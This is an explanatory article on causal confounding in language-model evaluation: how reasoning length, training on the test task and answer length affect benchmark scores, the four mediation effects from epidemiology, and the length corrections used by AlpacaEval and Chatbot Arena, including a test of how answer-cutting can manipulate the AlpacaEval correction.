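Hassid and colleagues found some evidence of this by counting words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often signal a change of approach. The 32-billion-parameter model's incorrect attempts at the mathematics problems averaged 352 of these words, compared with 95 in its correct attempts. Correct attempts also had fewer in almost all the comparisons between attempts of similar length. The count is crude because it includes every "but", but it suggests that attempts run long at least partly because they are going wrong.

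Length can be useful for choosing an answer even if it doesn't cause mistakes. Hassid and colleagues propose running several attempts in parallel, stopping as soon as the first three have finished, and taking their majority answer. On the mathematics problems, this beat an ordinary majority vote at every computing budget they tried, and was up to 33% faster. The method only requires length to predict mistakes, so its success doesn't show that the longer attempts would have been right if the model had written less.

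An evaluator has to set the length of a model's reasoning to find out whether length itself matters. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models reasoning budgets, either as a maximum number of tokens or as a setting of low, medium or high. They also sampled five attempts per question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length, much as Hassid and colleagues had done. Readers can therefore directly compare the effect of setting a budget with the pattern across unbudgeted attempts on the same tasks.

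One task is a trivial question, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, surrounded by irrelevant probabilities or code. Another is a set of logic puzzles in which the model must use a list of clues to work out who has which property.

| Task and model | From shorter to longer attempts at the same question | From smaller to larger budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with irrelevant numbers, Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 85–90% | A similar fall |
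| Counting with irrelevant numbers, DeepSeek R1 | Falls from 70% to 30% with five distractors | No such fall |
| Counting with irrelevant code, Claude Opus 4 | Falls | Falls further, from nearly 100% to about 80% |
| Counting with irrelevant code, o3 | Rises with one distractor, unclear with more | Rises |
| Logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 | Falls | Rises, falls, then recovers |

For Claude Opus 4 on the first task, the two kinds of evidence agree with each other and with the comparison across questions, where adding distractors made the reasoning longer and the answers less accurate. This is the strongest case that extra reasoning causes mistakes. For R1, accuracy fell sharply across the ranked attempts, but larger budgets did not reproduce the fall, as we would expect if wrong turns caused both the longer reasoning and the mistakes. A developer who relied on the ranked attempts would have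 expected a tighter budget to improve accuracy a lot, but it probably would not have.

Gema and colleagues also found that extra reasoning can do harm. They asked models to predict students' grades from their habits, without examples. Hours of study correlated with the real grades at 0.73, but as Claude Opus 4's reasoning budget increased, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, both much less informative. Giving the model examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this.

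In the budget experiments, every question got the same budgets, so difficulty could not influence them, but the models' actual reasoning length correlated only modestly with the length requested. Gema and colleagues sensibly compared average accuracy between budgets, because sorting the attempts by actual length would have allowed difficulty to confound the results again. However, a request to think harder may change how a model reasons as well as how much, just as the request for detail on AlpacaEval changed more than the length of the answers.

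They also designed their tasks to expose failures. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports a decline on questions that depend on factual knowledge. Its updated version cites a 2026 finding that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, partly because errors accumulate.

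All three kinds of evidence therefore show that longer reasoning is not reliably more accurate, but they differ on how much of the pattern is due to length. Comparisons across questions mix the effect of length with that of difficulty. Comparisons of repeated attempts probably exaggerate the harm in many cases but not all, since Claude Opus 4 lost more accuracy from larger budgets when the distractors were code. All these results come from models from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers may not apply to current models.

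### Training on the test task

Benchmark scores also depend on how well a model's training prepared it for the type of question. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about an evaluation during training, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the training data. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the actual test questions.

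Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues evaluated 56 base models, meaning models without the extra training that turns them into chatbots. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those from after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They then gave every model the same additional training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the newer and older models differed by only half a point on each test.

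A second experiment makes it unlikely that leaked test questions explain most of the original gap. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually don't list the answer options in the prompt. They check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Removing the list of options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead there to less than a point. Much of their apparent advantage in knowledge was skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

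The paper's title calls this confounding, but its own causal graph makes test-task training a mediator of the effect of a model's date. The date influences both the computing power and the amount of test-task training, and all three influence accuracy:

date → test-task training → accuracy

On this graph, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that 7.1 points of the newer models' advantage on MMLU came through test-task training and essentially none through any other route except computing power. For GSM8K, the estimates are 16.8 points and zero, but the estimate of zero has a standard error of 3.2 points, so other improvements could still have contributed several points.

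The word "confounds" does fit a different question, namely how much computing power improves accuracy. The same graph contains the path

computing power ← date → test-task training → accuracy

Newer models that used more computing power would also tend to be better prepared for the test, so a plain comparison would credit computing power with some of the effect of preparation. Training on the test task can also be a common cause of scores on different benchmarks. A model with a lot of practice at multiple choice will do better on every test in that format, and the resulting correlation between the tests could be mistaken for general knowledge.

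A company that will use a model as it is should look at the model's unadjusted scores, since the company benefits from the model's preparation whatever the reason for it. Adjusted scores are more useful to a company that plans to train the model further on its own task.

The adjustment assumes that the additional training has the same effect as earlier training on the test task, and that there is enough of it to remove the effect of any head start. The second assumption did not hold everywhere. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the adjustment only reduced the newer models' lead from 3.6 points to 2.4. MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, while most of the questions in the additional training had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the options to four, the adjustment reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. At least part of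 the remaining lead on MMLU Pro was therefore probably due to the mismatch between the training questions and the test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training each model on a benchmark's own practice data before testing it. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. With this training, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order on average, up from 76%.

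Agreement alone doesn't show that the new rankings are right, because the additional training could have imposed a common order. But Zhang and colleagues found that, for base models, how well a model predicted ordinary text before the additional training correlated strongly with its ranking afterwards (average τ of 0.78), so the training seems to have revealed a difference that was already there. The correlation may be somewhat inflated, because they excluded six benchmarks on which the training had gone wrong, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

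The method is meant to measure a model's potential, alongside ordinary testing. It costs more than ordinary testing and requires practice data, which many newer benchmarks don't provide. It also requires permission to train the model, and some commercial providers make that difficult.

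## What does it mean to hold length fixed?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the newer models' lead into a part that came through test-task training and a part that did not. Evaluators want to divide a model's lead in win rate the same way, and they usually call this holding length fixed. That could mean fixing every answer at the same length or fixing each answer at the length another model would have given it, and the results differ.

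Epidemiologists faced this problem first. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, write that most epidemiological papers discussed direct and indirect effects informally, and nobody had defined them mathematically for exposures that change over time until Robins did so in 1986. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, credits the definitions now in use to Robins and Greenland's *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992) and Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, originally 2001).

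### Four effects

Suppose a company is thinking of replacing an old model with a new one, and compares both with the same baseline. Suppose also that every answer is either short or long.

| | Chance of winning, short answer | Chance of winning, long answer | Share of answers that are long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| New model | 45% | 75% | 80% |

For now, the chances of winning are those we would see if somebody set the model and the length from outside. Let X be the model (0 for old, 1 for new), M the length and Y the verdict (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). Y(x, m) is the verdict that model x would get at length m, and M(x) is the length that model x would produce if nobody set the length. E denotes the average over prompts.

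The total effect lets each model write at its own length:

E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The new model wins 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 75 = 69% of the time and the old one 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44%, so the total effect is 25 percentage points.

The controlled direct effect sets one length m for everybody:

E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

The direct effect is 5 points if all answers are short and 15 if all are long. "Direct" means only that the effect does not pass through length. A judge who doesn't know which model wrote an answer can respond only to the text, so the direct effect passes through the text's other features, such as accuracy and tone.

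The natural direct effect gives the new model the lengths that the old model would have chosen:

E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

If only 20% of its answers were long, the new model would win 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 75 = 51% of the time, 7 points more than the old model. Pearl shows that, in simple cases without confounding, this effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each length occurs under the old condition. Here the average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 points.

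Pearl based the definition on a US court's test for discrimination in hiring, which is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and nothing else had changed. He also describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain treatment, which works for this patient only with aspirin. The treatment has no natural direct effect on this patient, because the patient would not take aspirin without it. It does have a controlled direct effect if a doctor prescribes aspirin whether or not the patient gets the treatment.

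The natural indirect effect keeps the old model and changes only its lengths, to those the new model would have chosen:

E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The old model would then win 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 56% of the time, a gain of 12 points. There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the length of every answer removes the path that an indirect effect measures.

### Why 7 and 12 do not add up to 25

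The two natural effects add up to 19 points, 6 short of the total, because the model and the length interact. Writing a long answer instead of a short one gains the old model 20 points and the new model 30, a difference of 10. The new model also writes long answers 60 percentage points more often, so the interaction adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. Neither natural effect includes these points, because the direct effect keeps the old lengths and the indirect effect keeps the old model.

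VanderWeele treats this remainder as a separate component, the mediated interaction, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives its formula. With short answers as the reference, his full four-part decomposition gives a controlled direct effect of 5 points, 2 points of interaction that would arise even at the old model's lengths, 12 points of pure mediation and 6 of mediated interaction.

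Many researchers instead assign the 6 points to one of the two natural effects. VanderWeele defines the natural indirect effect with the new model in both terms, so it is 69 − 51 = 18 points, which adds to the direct effect of 7 to give 25. Someone could equally well keep the indirect effect at 12 and assign the remaining 13 to the direct effect. The share of the lead that "comes through length" is therefore 48% under Pearl's definition and 72% under VanderWeele's, for the same data.

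Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, suggest choosing which pair to report based on the research question. Someone who assumes the new model is better in other ways, and asks whether length adds anything, should report 7 and 18. A skeptic who assumes length has an effect, and asks whether the new model has any other advantage, should report 12 and 13. Someone who assumes neither should report both pairs. This is sensible advice, although a reader who sees only one pair may not realize there was a choice.

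Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, object that the split between direct and indirect effects can change when the comparison is reversed. Under Pearl's definitions, the direct effect is 28% of the gain from switching to the new model (7 out of 25) but 52% of the loss from switching back (13 out of 25). In their most extreme example, smoking more raises the risk of heart disease entirely through blood pressure, while smoking less lowers it without involving blood pressure. Their main remedy adds up the effects of many small changes in the treatment, so it doesn't help with a choice between two models.

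Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't solve the problem either. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* works through an example where subtraction gives the correct indirect effect, but that example assumes there is no interaction and that the direct effect is the same at every level of the mediator. In the example here, subtraction would give 20 points at short length and 10 at long.

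### Why random assignment is not enough

So far the chances of winning have been effects of setting the model and the length. An evaluator usually has only average win rates among the short and long answers that each model happened to write. VanderWeele lists four conditions for getting direct and indirect effects from such data:

1. There is no unmeasured common cause of model and verdict.
2. There is no unmeasured common cause of length and verdict.
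3. There is no unmeasured common cause of model and length.
4. The model does not affect any common cause of length and verdict.

Controlled direct effects need only the first two assumptions. Natural effects need all four, and *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* states that the fourth rules out measured common causes as well as unmeasured ones. Overlap is also necessary. If the new model never wrote short answers, the data could not show that it wins 45% of the time with them.

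Giving both models the same prompts, or assigning prompts at random, satisfies the first and third conditions but doesn't help with the other two, because nobody assigned the lengths. VanderWeele gives an example from a randomized trial in which cognitive behavioral therapy reduced depression, but the patients who received it also took more antidepressants. An analysis that ignored the common causes of antidepressant use and depression made the drugs appear to worsen depression, probably because patients in more difficult circumstances, such as a bereavement, were more likely to take them.

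Content causes the same trouble for length. If a model decides what to cover and this determines how much it writes, the graph contains

model → content → length

length ← content → verdict

Content is then a common cause of length and verdict, so leaving it unmeasured violates the second condition. The model also affects content, which violates the fourth condition whether or not content is measured. Abécassis, Zenati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* that such a variable is another mediator.

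The consequences can be large. Suppose answers are either thorough or thin, thorough answers win 80% of the time and thin ones 30%, and neither length nor the model's name makes any further difference.

| | Thorough among short answers | Thorough among long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 60% |
| New model | 30% | 90% |

These figures reproduce every win rate in the first table. For example, the new model's long answers win 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75% of the time. But length now has no effect on anyone's verdict, so the natural indirect effect is 0 and the natural direct effect is the full 25 points. An evaluator who recorded only models, lengths and verdicts would still calculate 12 and 7.

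Recording thoroughness and adding it to an ordinary regression would produce a different mistake. The two models win equally often among equally thorough answers, so the regression would show no direct effect of the new model, even though that model wins by writing thorough answers. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* describes this dilemma, in which an analyst has to adjust for a variable because it is a confounder but must not adjust for it because it is also a mediator.

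For controlled direct effects there is a way out, which Robins worked out for treatments given in sequence. Richardson and Rotnitzky present it as the g-formula. With the model as the first treatment, length as the second, and content C in between, it becomes

E[Y(x, m)] = Σ꜀ E[Y | X = x, M = m, C = c] × P(C = c | X = x)

This formula weights each model by its own mix of content, whereas ordinary adjustment would use the same mix for both. The new model's answers are thorough 78% of the time and the old model's 28%, which gives win rates of 69% and 44% at either length. The controlled direct effect is therefore 25 points, which is the correct value. The formula works only if the evaluator has measured all the relevant content, and thoroughness is much harder to record than word count.

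Natural effects still cannot be identified in general. According to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that identifying them in most settings requires that the treatment not affect any confounder of the mediator and the outcome. A natural direct effect combines the new model's content with the length the old model produced for its own content, and no ordinary record contains that combination. Naimi (2014) reviews the dispute over whether quantities that mix two incompatible situations in this way have a clear interpretation.

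Pearl notes that researchers can rarely test the same patient both with and without a treatment. Evaluators, by contrast, can send the same prompt to two models and see both lengths, but this doesn't reveal how the new model's answer would have done at the old model's length. Robins and Greenland showed that even a trial in which every participant receives both exposures can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Evaluators therefore have to change the length itself without changing the content.

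### An effect divided by word count

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the retailer Gap Inc. that shows how these problems arise in practice. The researchers randomly divided 194 pairs of employees into two groups and gave each pair 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. All the pairs could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. One group worked however they liked. The other had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

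An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the plans out of 22. Among the pairs who produced a plan, those assigned to the protocol averaged 10.68 and the others 15.63, a difference of −4.96 before rounding. This is the effect of being told to follow the protocol, which many pairs could not do. Of the 62 assigned pairs with compliance data, 23 were unable to meet. The assigned pairs' plans were also shorter, averaging 454 words against 740, and the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with word count. A mediation analysis attributed −1.61 of the difference to word count and the remaining −3.34 to a direct effect.

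According to the paper, the judge may have marked plans down for being concise rather than for being worse. But the shorter plans may also have had less content that earned points. The scoring rules gave half a point each time a plan described an opportunity clearly, named a specific system or person, detailed the impact or assessed feasibility, so a plan with more of these things would be longer and would also deserve a higher score. The protocol probably affected how much the pairs had to say, since it took up time they could have spent on the plan. Content would then be a common cause of word count and score that the treatment affected, which violates the fourth condition. If so, −1.61 probably exaggerates the effect of word count itself.

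Adding word count to an ordinary regression also gave a direct effect of −3.34. VanderWeele shows that the two methods must agree in linear models without interaction, so the match suggests that the analysis did not allow for an interaction like the one in the example above.

The total of −4.96 is uncertain too. All the pairs assigned to the protocol worked in the afternoon, and all the others worked in the morning. Also, 27% of the protocol pairs produced no plan, compared with 4% of the others. Farach and colleagues calculate that afternoon tiredness would need about three times the largest effect in the literature to explain the whole difference. They also find that even worst-case assumptions about the missing plans leave a difference of −3.34, which matches the direct effect only by coincidence. Human graders ranked the plans much as the judge did. It is therefore fairly likely that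 requiring the protocol made the plans worse, but much less clear how much of the loss came through length.

### Which effect for which decision

A company that will use the new model without modifying it should look at the total effect of 25 points. Pearl also recommends the total effect for a drug whose side effects lead patients to take aspirin, if doctors want to know how much the drug helps under existing habits. The total effect is also the easiest of the four effects to estimate, because randomly assigning prompts is enough.

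Comparing the models' ability at a fixed length requires a controlled direct effect, and someone has to choose the length. The new model leads by 5 points in an app that has room only for short answers, and by 15 in a tool that writes long reports. The length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues is an attempt at this kind of comparison. VanderWeele thinks controlled effects are often more relevant to policy than natural ones, because they describe what would remain of an effect after someone intervened on the mediator. The new model's lead would shrink by 80% if every answer were made short, but by only 40% if every answer were made long.

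Predicting what happens when a developer tells the new model to be brief is harder. Nguyen and colleagues would class this as an interventional question, meaning one about a hypothetical change to the treatment or the mediator, rather than an attempt to explain an effect that has already occurred. The answer depends on what the instruction does to the lengths. If the first table gives the true effects of length, the predictions are:

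| Effect of the instruction on the new model | New model's win rate | Lead over the unchanged old model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 25 points |
| 30% of answers are still long | 54% | 10 points |
| Lengths match the old model's | 51% | 7 points |
| Every answer is short | 45% | 1 point |

The third row is the natural direct effect. Pearl recommends it for a similar decision, where a manufacturer wants to know whether a drug would still work if it no longer caused the headaches that make patients take aspirin. The last row differs from the controlled direct effect of 5 points because the old model did not receive the instruction.

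These predictions all assume that an answer shortened on request does as well as the short answers the model already writes. If thoroughness explains the win rates instead, the new model would still win 69% of the time if it kept its answers brief without leaving anything out, but would do worse if it dropped content to save words. A developer can avoid guessing by treating the instruction to be brief as the cause and measuring its total effect, as Dubois and colleagues did with their request for concise answers.

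## Can regression remove the effect of length from a leaderboard?

Regression takes the least work of the ways to hold length fixed, because it needs no new answers or verdicts. An analyst fits a formula that predicts verdicts from the model and the length of its answers, then uses it to calculate the win rate at equal lengths. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena have both published scores corrected this way since 2024. The corrections make it harder for a model to move up the leaderboard by writing more, but they can also remove credit for what the extra words contain.

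### How the AlpacaEval correction works

The original AlpacaEval did not correct for length, because its developers had found that people, like the AI judge, tended to prefer longer answers. As the leaderboard grew, models began to exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably would not have worked on people. Dubois and colleagues therefore asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

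They predict each verdict with a logistic regression, which works in log-odds: the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance. For model m, baseline b and prompt x, the formula is

log-odds of winning = (θₘ − θ_b) + φₘ × tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The first term is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second, d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so extra length matters less and less. For example, tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(2) is 0.96. In the last term, γₓ is the prompt's difficulty for the baseline, and the ψ coefficients let the effect of difficulty vary between models.

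Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of all 805 prompts once, using every model on the leaderboard. They then fit each model's other coefficients using only the verdicts on that model, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

The length-controlled win rate is the average chance of winning across prompts, recalculated with the length term set to zero. Suppose a model has a general advantage of −0.4 and a length coefficient φ of 1, and the prompt term is zero. When its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its log-odds of winning are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, which is a 59% chance. Without the length term, its log-odds are −0.4, which is a 40% chance.

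The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if A scores 40% against B, then B scores 60% against A. Dividing a win rate by length would not generally preserve these properties.

### What the correction changed

The experiment with concise and detailed instructions tests whether regression removes the effect of length, because a score that doesn't depend on length should change less when a developer asks for more words.

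| Model | Plain win rate, concise to detailed | Change in points | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline | 22.9% to 64.3% | +41.4 | 41.9% to 51.6% | +9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | +10.9 | 23.0% to 23.2% | +0.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4% to 23.2% | +13.8 | 21.6% to 33.8% | +12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | +15.2 | 18.2% to 30.3% | +12.1 |
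| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | +5.4 | 15.8% to 22.0% | +6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | +0.9 | 4.5% to 6.8% | +2.3 |

Dubois and colleagues report that the normalized standard deviation across the three instructions fell from 25% to 10%. In percentage points, the improvement varied between models. The range shrank from 41.4 points to 9.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and almost vanished for Mixtral, but it fell only from 15.2 to 12.1 for Claude 2.1 and grew slightly for the two weakest models. Percentage points somewhat understate the correction's effect, because a given change in log-odds moves a win rate more when the rate is closer to 50%. In log-odds, the range fell by about 78% for GPT-4 Turbo and 42% for Claude 2.1, but still rose slightly for Alpaca.

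The correction therefore left some room for gaming. With standard instructions, Claude 2.1 had a corrected score of 25.3%, compared with 30.2% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its corrected score to 30.3%, about level with GPT-4.

It is harder to say what these scores should have been. GPT-4 Turbo may have left out useful material when told to be concise, in which case its corrected score of 41.9% should be below 50%. Asking Mixtral for detail may have improved its answers, in which case its score should have risen instead of staying nearly constant. A stable score is desirable only if the instructions changed nothing except length.

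The correction also rearranged the leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's on average, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places. A version of Mistral trained by the company Snorkel, with answers about 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Most of the models that fell furthest were open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues note that we would expect this if the models' developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

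### The missing variable

The regression has terms for the model, the length and the prompt, but none for content. A simplified linear version shows why this matters. Let L be how much longer an answer is than the baseline's and C how much better its content is, and suppose that

score = a × C + b × L + noise

C = δ × L + variation unrelated to length

Here a is the effect of content on the judge's score, b is the effect of length itself, and δ is how much content tends to improve with each extra unit of length as a model moves from prompt to prompt. An analyst who doesn't measure C can substitute the second equation into the first:

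score = (b + aδ) × L + variation unrelated to length

The fitted coefficient for length is therefore b + aδ rather than b. If a = 1, b = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.7, of which 0.2 is the effect of length and 0.5 is the effect of the content that comes with it.

The correction subtracts 0.7 for each unit of a model's average extra length. The next table applies it to three invented models.

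| Model's average answer compared with the baseline's | Plain lead | Lead without the effect of length itself | Lead after the regression correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit longer, content better by 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One unit longer, content no better | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| One unit shorter, content just as good | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first model writes better answers, but the corrected score does not reflect this. The third model leads only because its answers are short. The correction ranks the second model's padded answers below the first model's fuller ones, but the uncorrected score already did so.

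The error can also go in the opposite direction. If a model writes most when its answers are worst, δ is negative. With δ = −0.5, the fitted coefficient is −0.3, and the judge would appear to penalize length even though it slightly rewards it.

AlpacaEval also fits a separate length coefficient, δ, for each model, which can penalize a model for adding words where they help. Suppose two models have equally good content on average and equally long answers, but one uses extra words mainly where they help and the other adds them regardless of need. The first has a larger δ, so it gets a larger penalty. The prompt term doesn't prevent this, because two answers to the same prompt can differ in both length and content.

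The corrected score is still a reasonable estimate of how well the model does on prompts where it happens to write about as much as the baseline. In the linear example, the first model's content is on average no better than the baseline's on those prompts, so its lead there is zero. The same score would predict the effect of an instruction to write less if the model dropped content along with words at the usual rate. It would be too low for a model that could keep its content and cut only filler. Dubois and colleagues wanted the controlled direct effect, which is the lead that would remain if someone set the lengths equal. A regression that omits content would give them that effect only if content were unrelated to length or had no effect on the judge.

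### Cutting answers to raise the score

Dubois and colleagues found a way to exploit the missing variable. A developer keeps the model's answers that are much better than the baseline's and about the same length, and cuts all the others to a few characters. Nearly all the full-length answers then win, while the shortened ones nearly always lose. A regression fitted to these verdicts attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would win far more often if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

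When the attack was tried on answers from GPT-4, the plain win rate was only 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate without any safeguard was 25.9%. The attacker chose which answers to shorten based on their quality, so an answer's quality determined its length.

As a safeguard, they added regularization, which penalizes large values of the length coefficient during fitting. The regression then attributes poor results to the model's general advantage first, and uses length only for what is left over. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the plain win rate. They say the penalty had no noticeable effect on models whose outputs had not been manipulated.

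They also tested two simpler corrections that others had proposed. The length-balanced win rate averages a model's results on prompts where it wrote more than the baseline with its results on prompts where it wrote less. The length-normalized win rate divides the plain win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Score | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to concise or detailed instructions | Gain from cutting bad answers |
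|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.94 | 26% | 0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

The length-balanced rate is easy to manipulate because a few excellent long answers can make up half the score. The length-normalized rate resists the attack better than the regression does. Dubois and colleagues still chose the regression because it did better on the other two measures and its results are easier to interpret.

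### Models that never write short answers

If all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, there are no answers of equal length to compare. The regression still produces a score, but that score depends on the shape of the regression formula.

In the AlpacaEval formula, this happens when every answer is at least two standard deviations longer than the baseline's. The tanh is then between 0.96 and 1 on every prompt, so the length term is nearly constant, and we can estimate little more from the verdicts than the sum of the model's general advantage and its length coefficient. Suppose the sum is 0.4. If length has no effect, the general advantage is 0.4 and the corrected win rate is 60%. If the length coefficient is 1, the general advantage is −0.6 and the corrected win rate is 35%. Both versions fit the verdicts about equally well. The penalty on large length coefficients,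 which is a safeguard against cut answers, favors the first version, so it may help a model that is always verbose.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* gives this reason for distrusting the length-controlled score of one model, which was trained to imitate a stronger model's answers. All the models below started as Llama 3 8B Instruct. The paper also tested them on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers.

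| Training | Change in average length (characters) | Change in length-controlled win rate | Best change on MixEval-Hard (June / August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own method, on minimally revised answers | +520 | +5.08 | +7.65 / +5.95 |
| Imitating a stronger model's answers | +1,883 | +6.99 | +2.45 / +5.05 |
| Comparing a stronger model's answers with its own, using another of the paper's methods | +10,001 | +1.87 | −6.50 / +1.65 |

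The imitating model has the best length-controlled score of the three but is behind the first model on both versions of MixEval-Hard. The third model is an even more extreme case. Its length-controlled score rose even though its answers grew by 10,001 characters on average and its MixEval-Hard results were mixed at best.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. MixEval-Hard tests whether answers are correct, and a model could get better at open-ended requests without improving on it. The average length is also weak evidence about overlap, because a few very long answers could raise it while many others stayed short. Counting how many of the 805 answers are close to the baseline's length would check overlap more directly.

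If there are too few, the paper suggests asking the model for shorter or longer answers. That would supply the missing lengths, but the new answers may also differ in content. Increasing overlap therefore may not solve the separate problem of missing content.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began as an academic project and is now a company called Arena, after a period as LMArena. It has no fixed baseline, and its ordinary leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, with one score β for each language model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, added four features of the answers:

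log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The z's are differences between the two answers in length, measured in tokens, and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists written in Markdown, a simple code for formatting text. LMSYS divided each difference by the total for both answers, so 20 extra tokens count for 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. It then normalized the features to make their coefficients comparable.

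| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Normalization usually gives each feature a standard deviation of 1. If it does here, then when two models are otherwise equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of the time.

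Leaving a variable out of a regression can inflate the coefficients of the others. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression included length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent appeal of lists was an association with length. The coefficient for length could shrink in the same way if the regression also included a good measure of content. LMSYS acknowledges this possibility and gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it longer and may also make it better.

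The corrected ranking keeps only the β scores. For some models, the change was large:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth place to eleventh, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. A model's gain depends on both the coefficients and how much its style differs from its rivals'. Controlling only for formatting also partly corrects for length, because the two are correlated.

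Unlike AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models. A single developer would find it harder to distort that coefficient by shortening its bad answers, because votes on every other model also help determine it. A model that always writes long answers is also less of a problem, because other models supply the comparisons at equal length. However, this approach assumes that length has the same effect on votes for every model and every prompt.

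That assumption is doubtful. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company noticed that style affected votes differently for answers based on web searches than for ordinary chat. It made the uncorrected ranking the default for search while it studied the difference. For ordinary chat, the coefficients seem steady over time, as LMArena (2025) found in votes from April to July 2025. But a biased coefficient can also stay steady if the relationship between length and content doesn't change.

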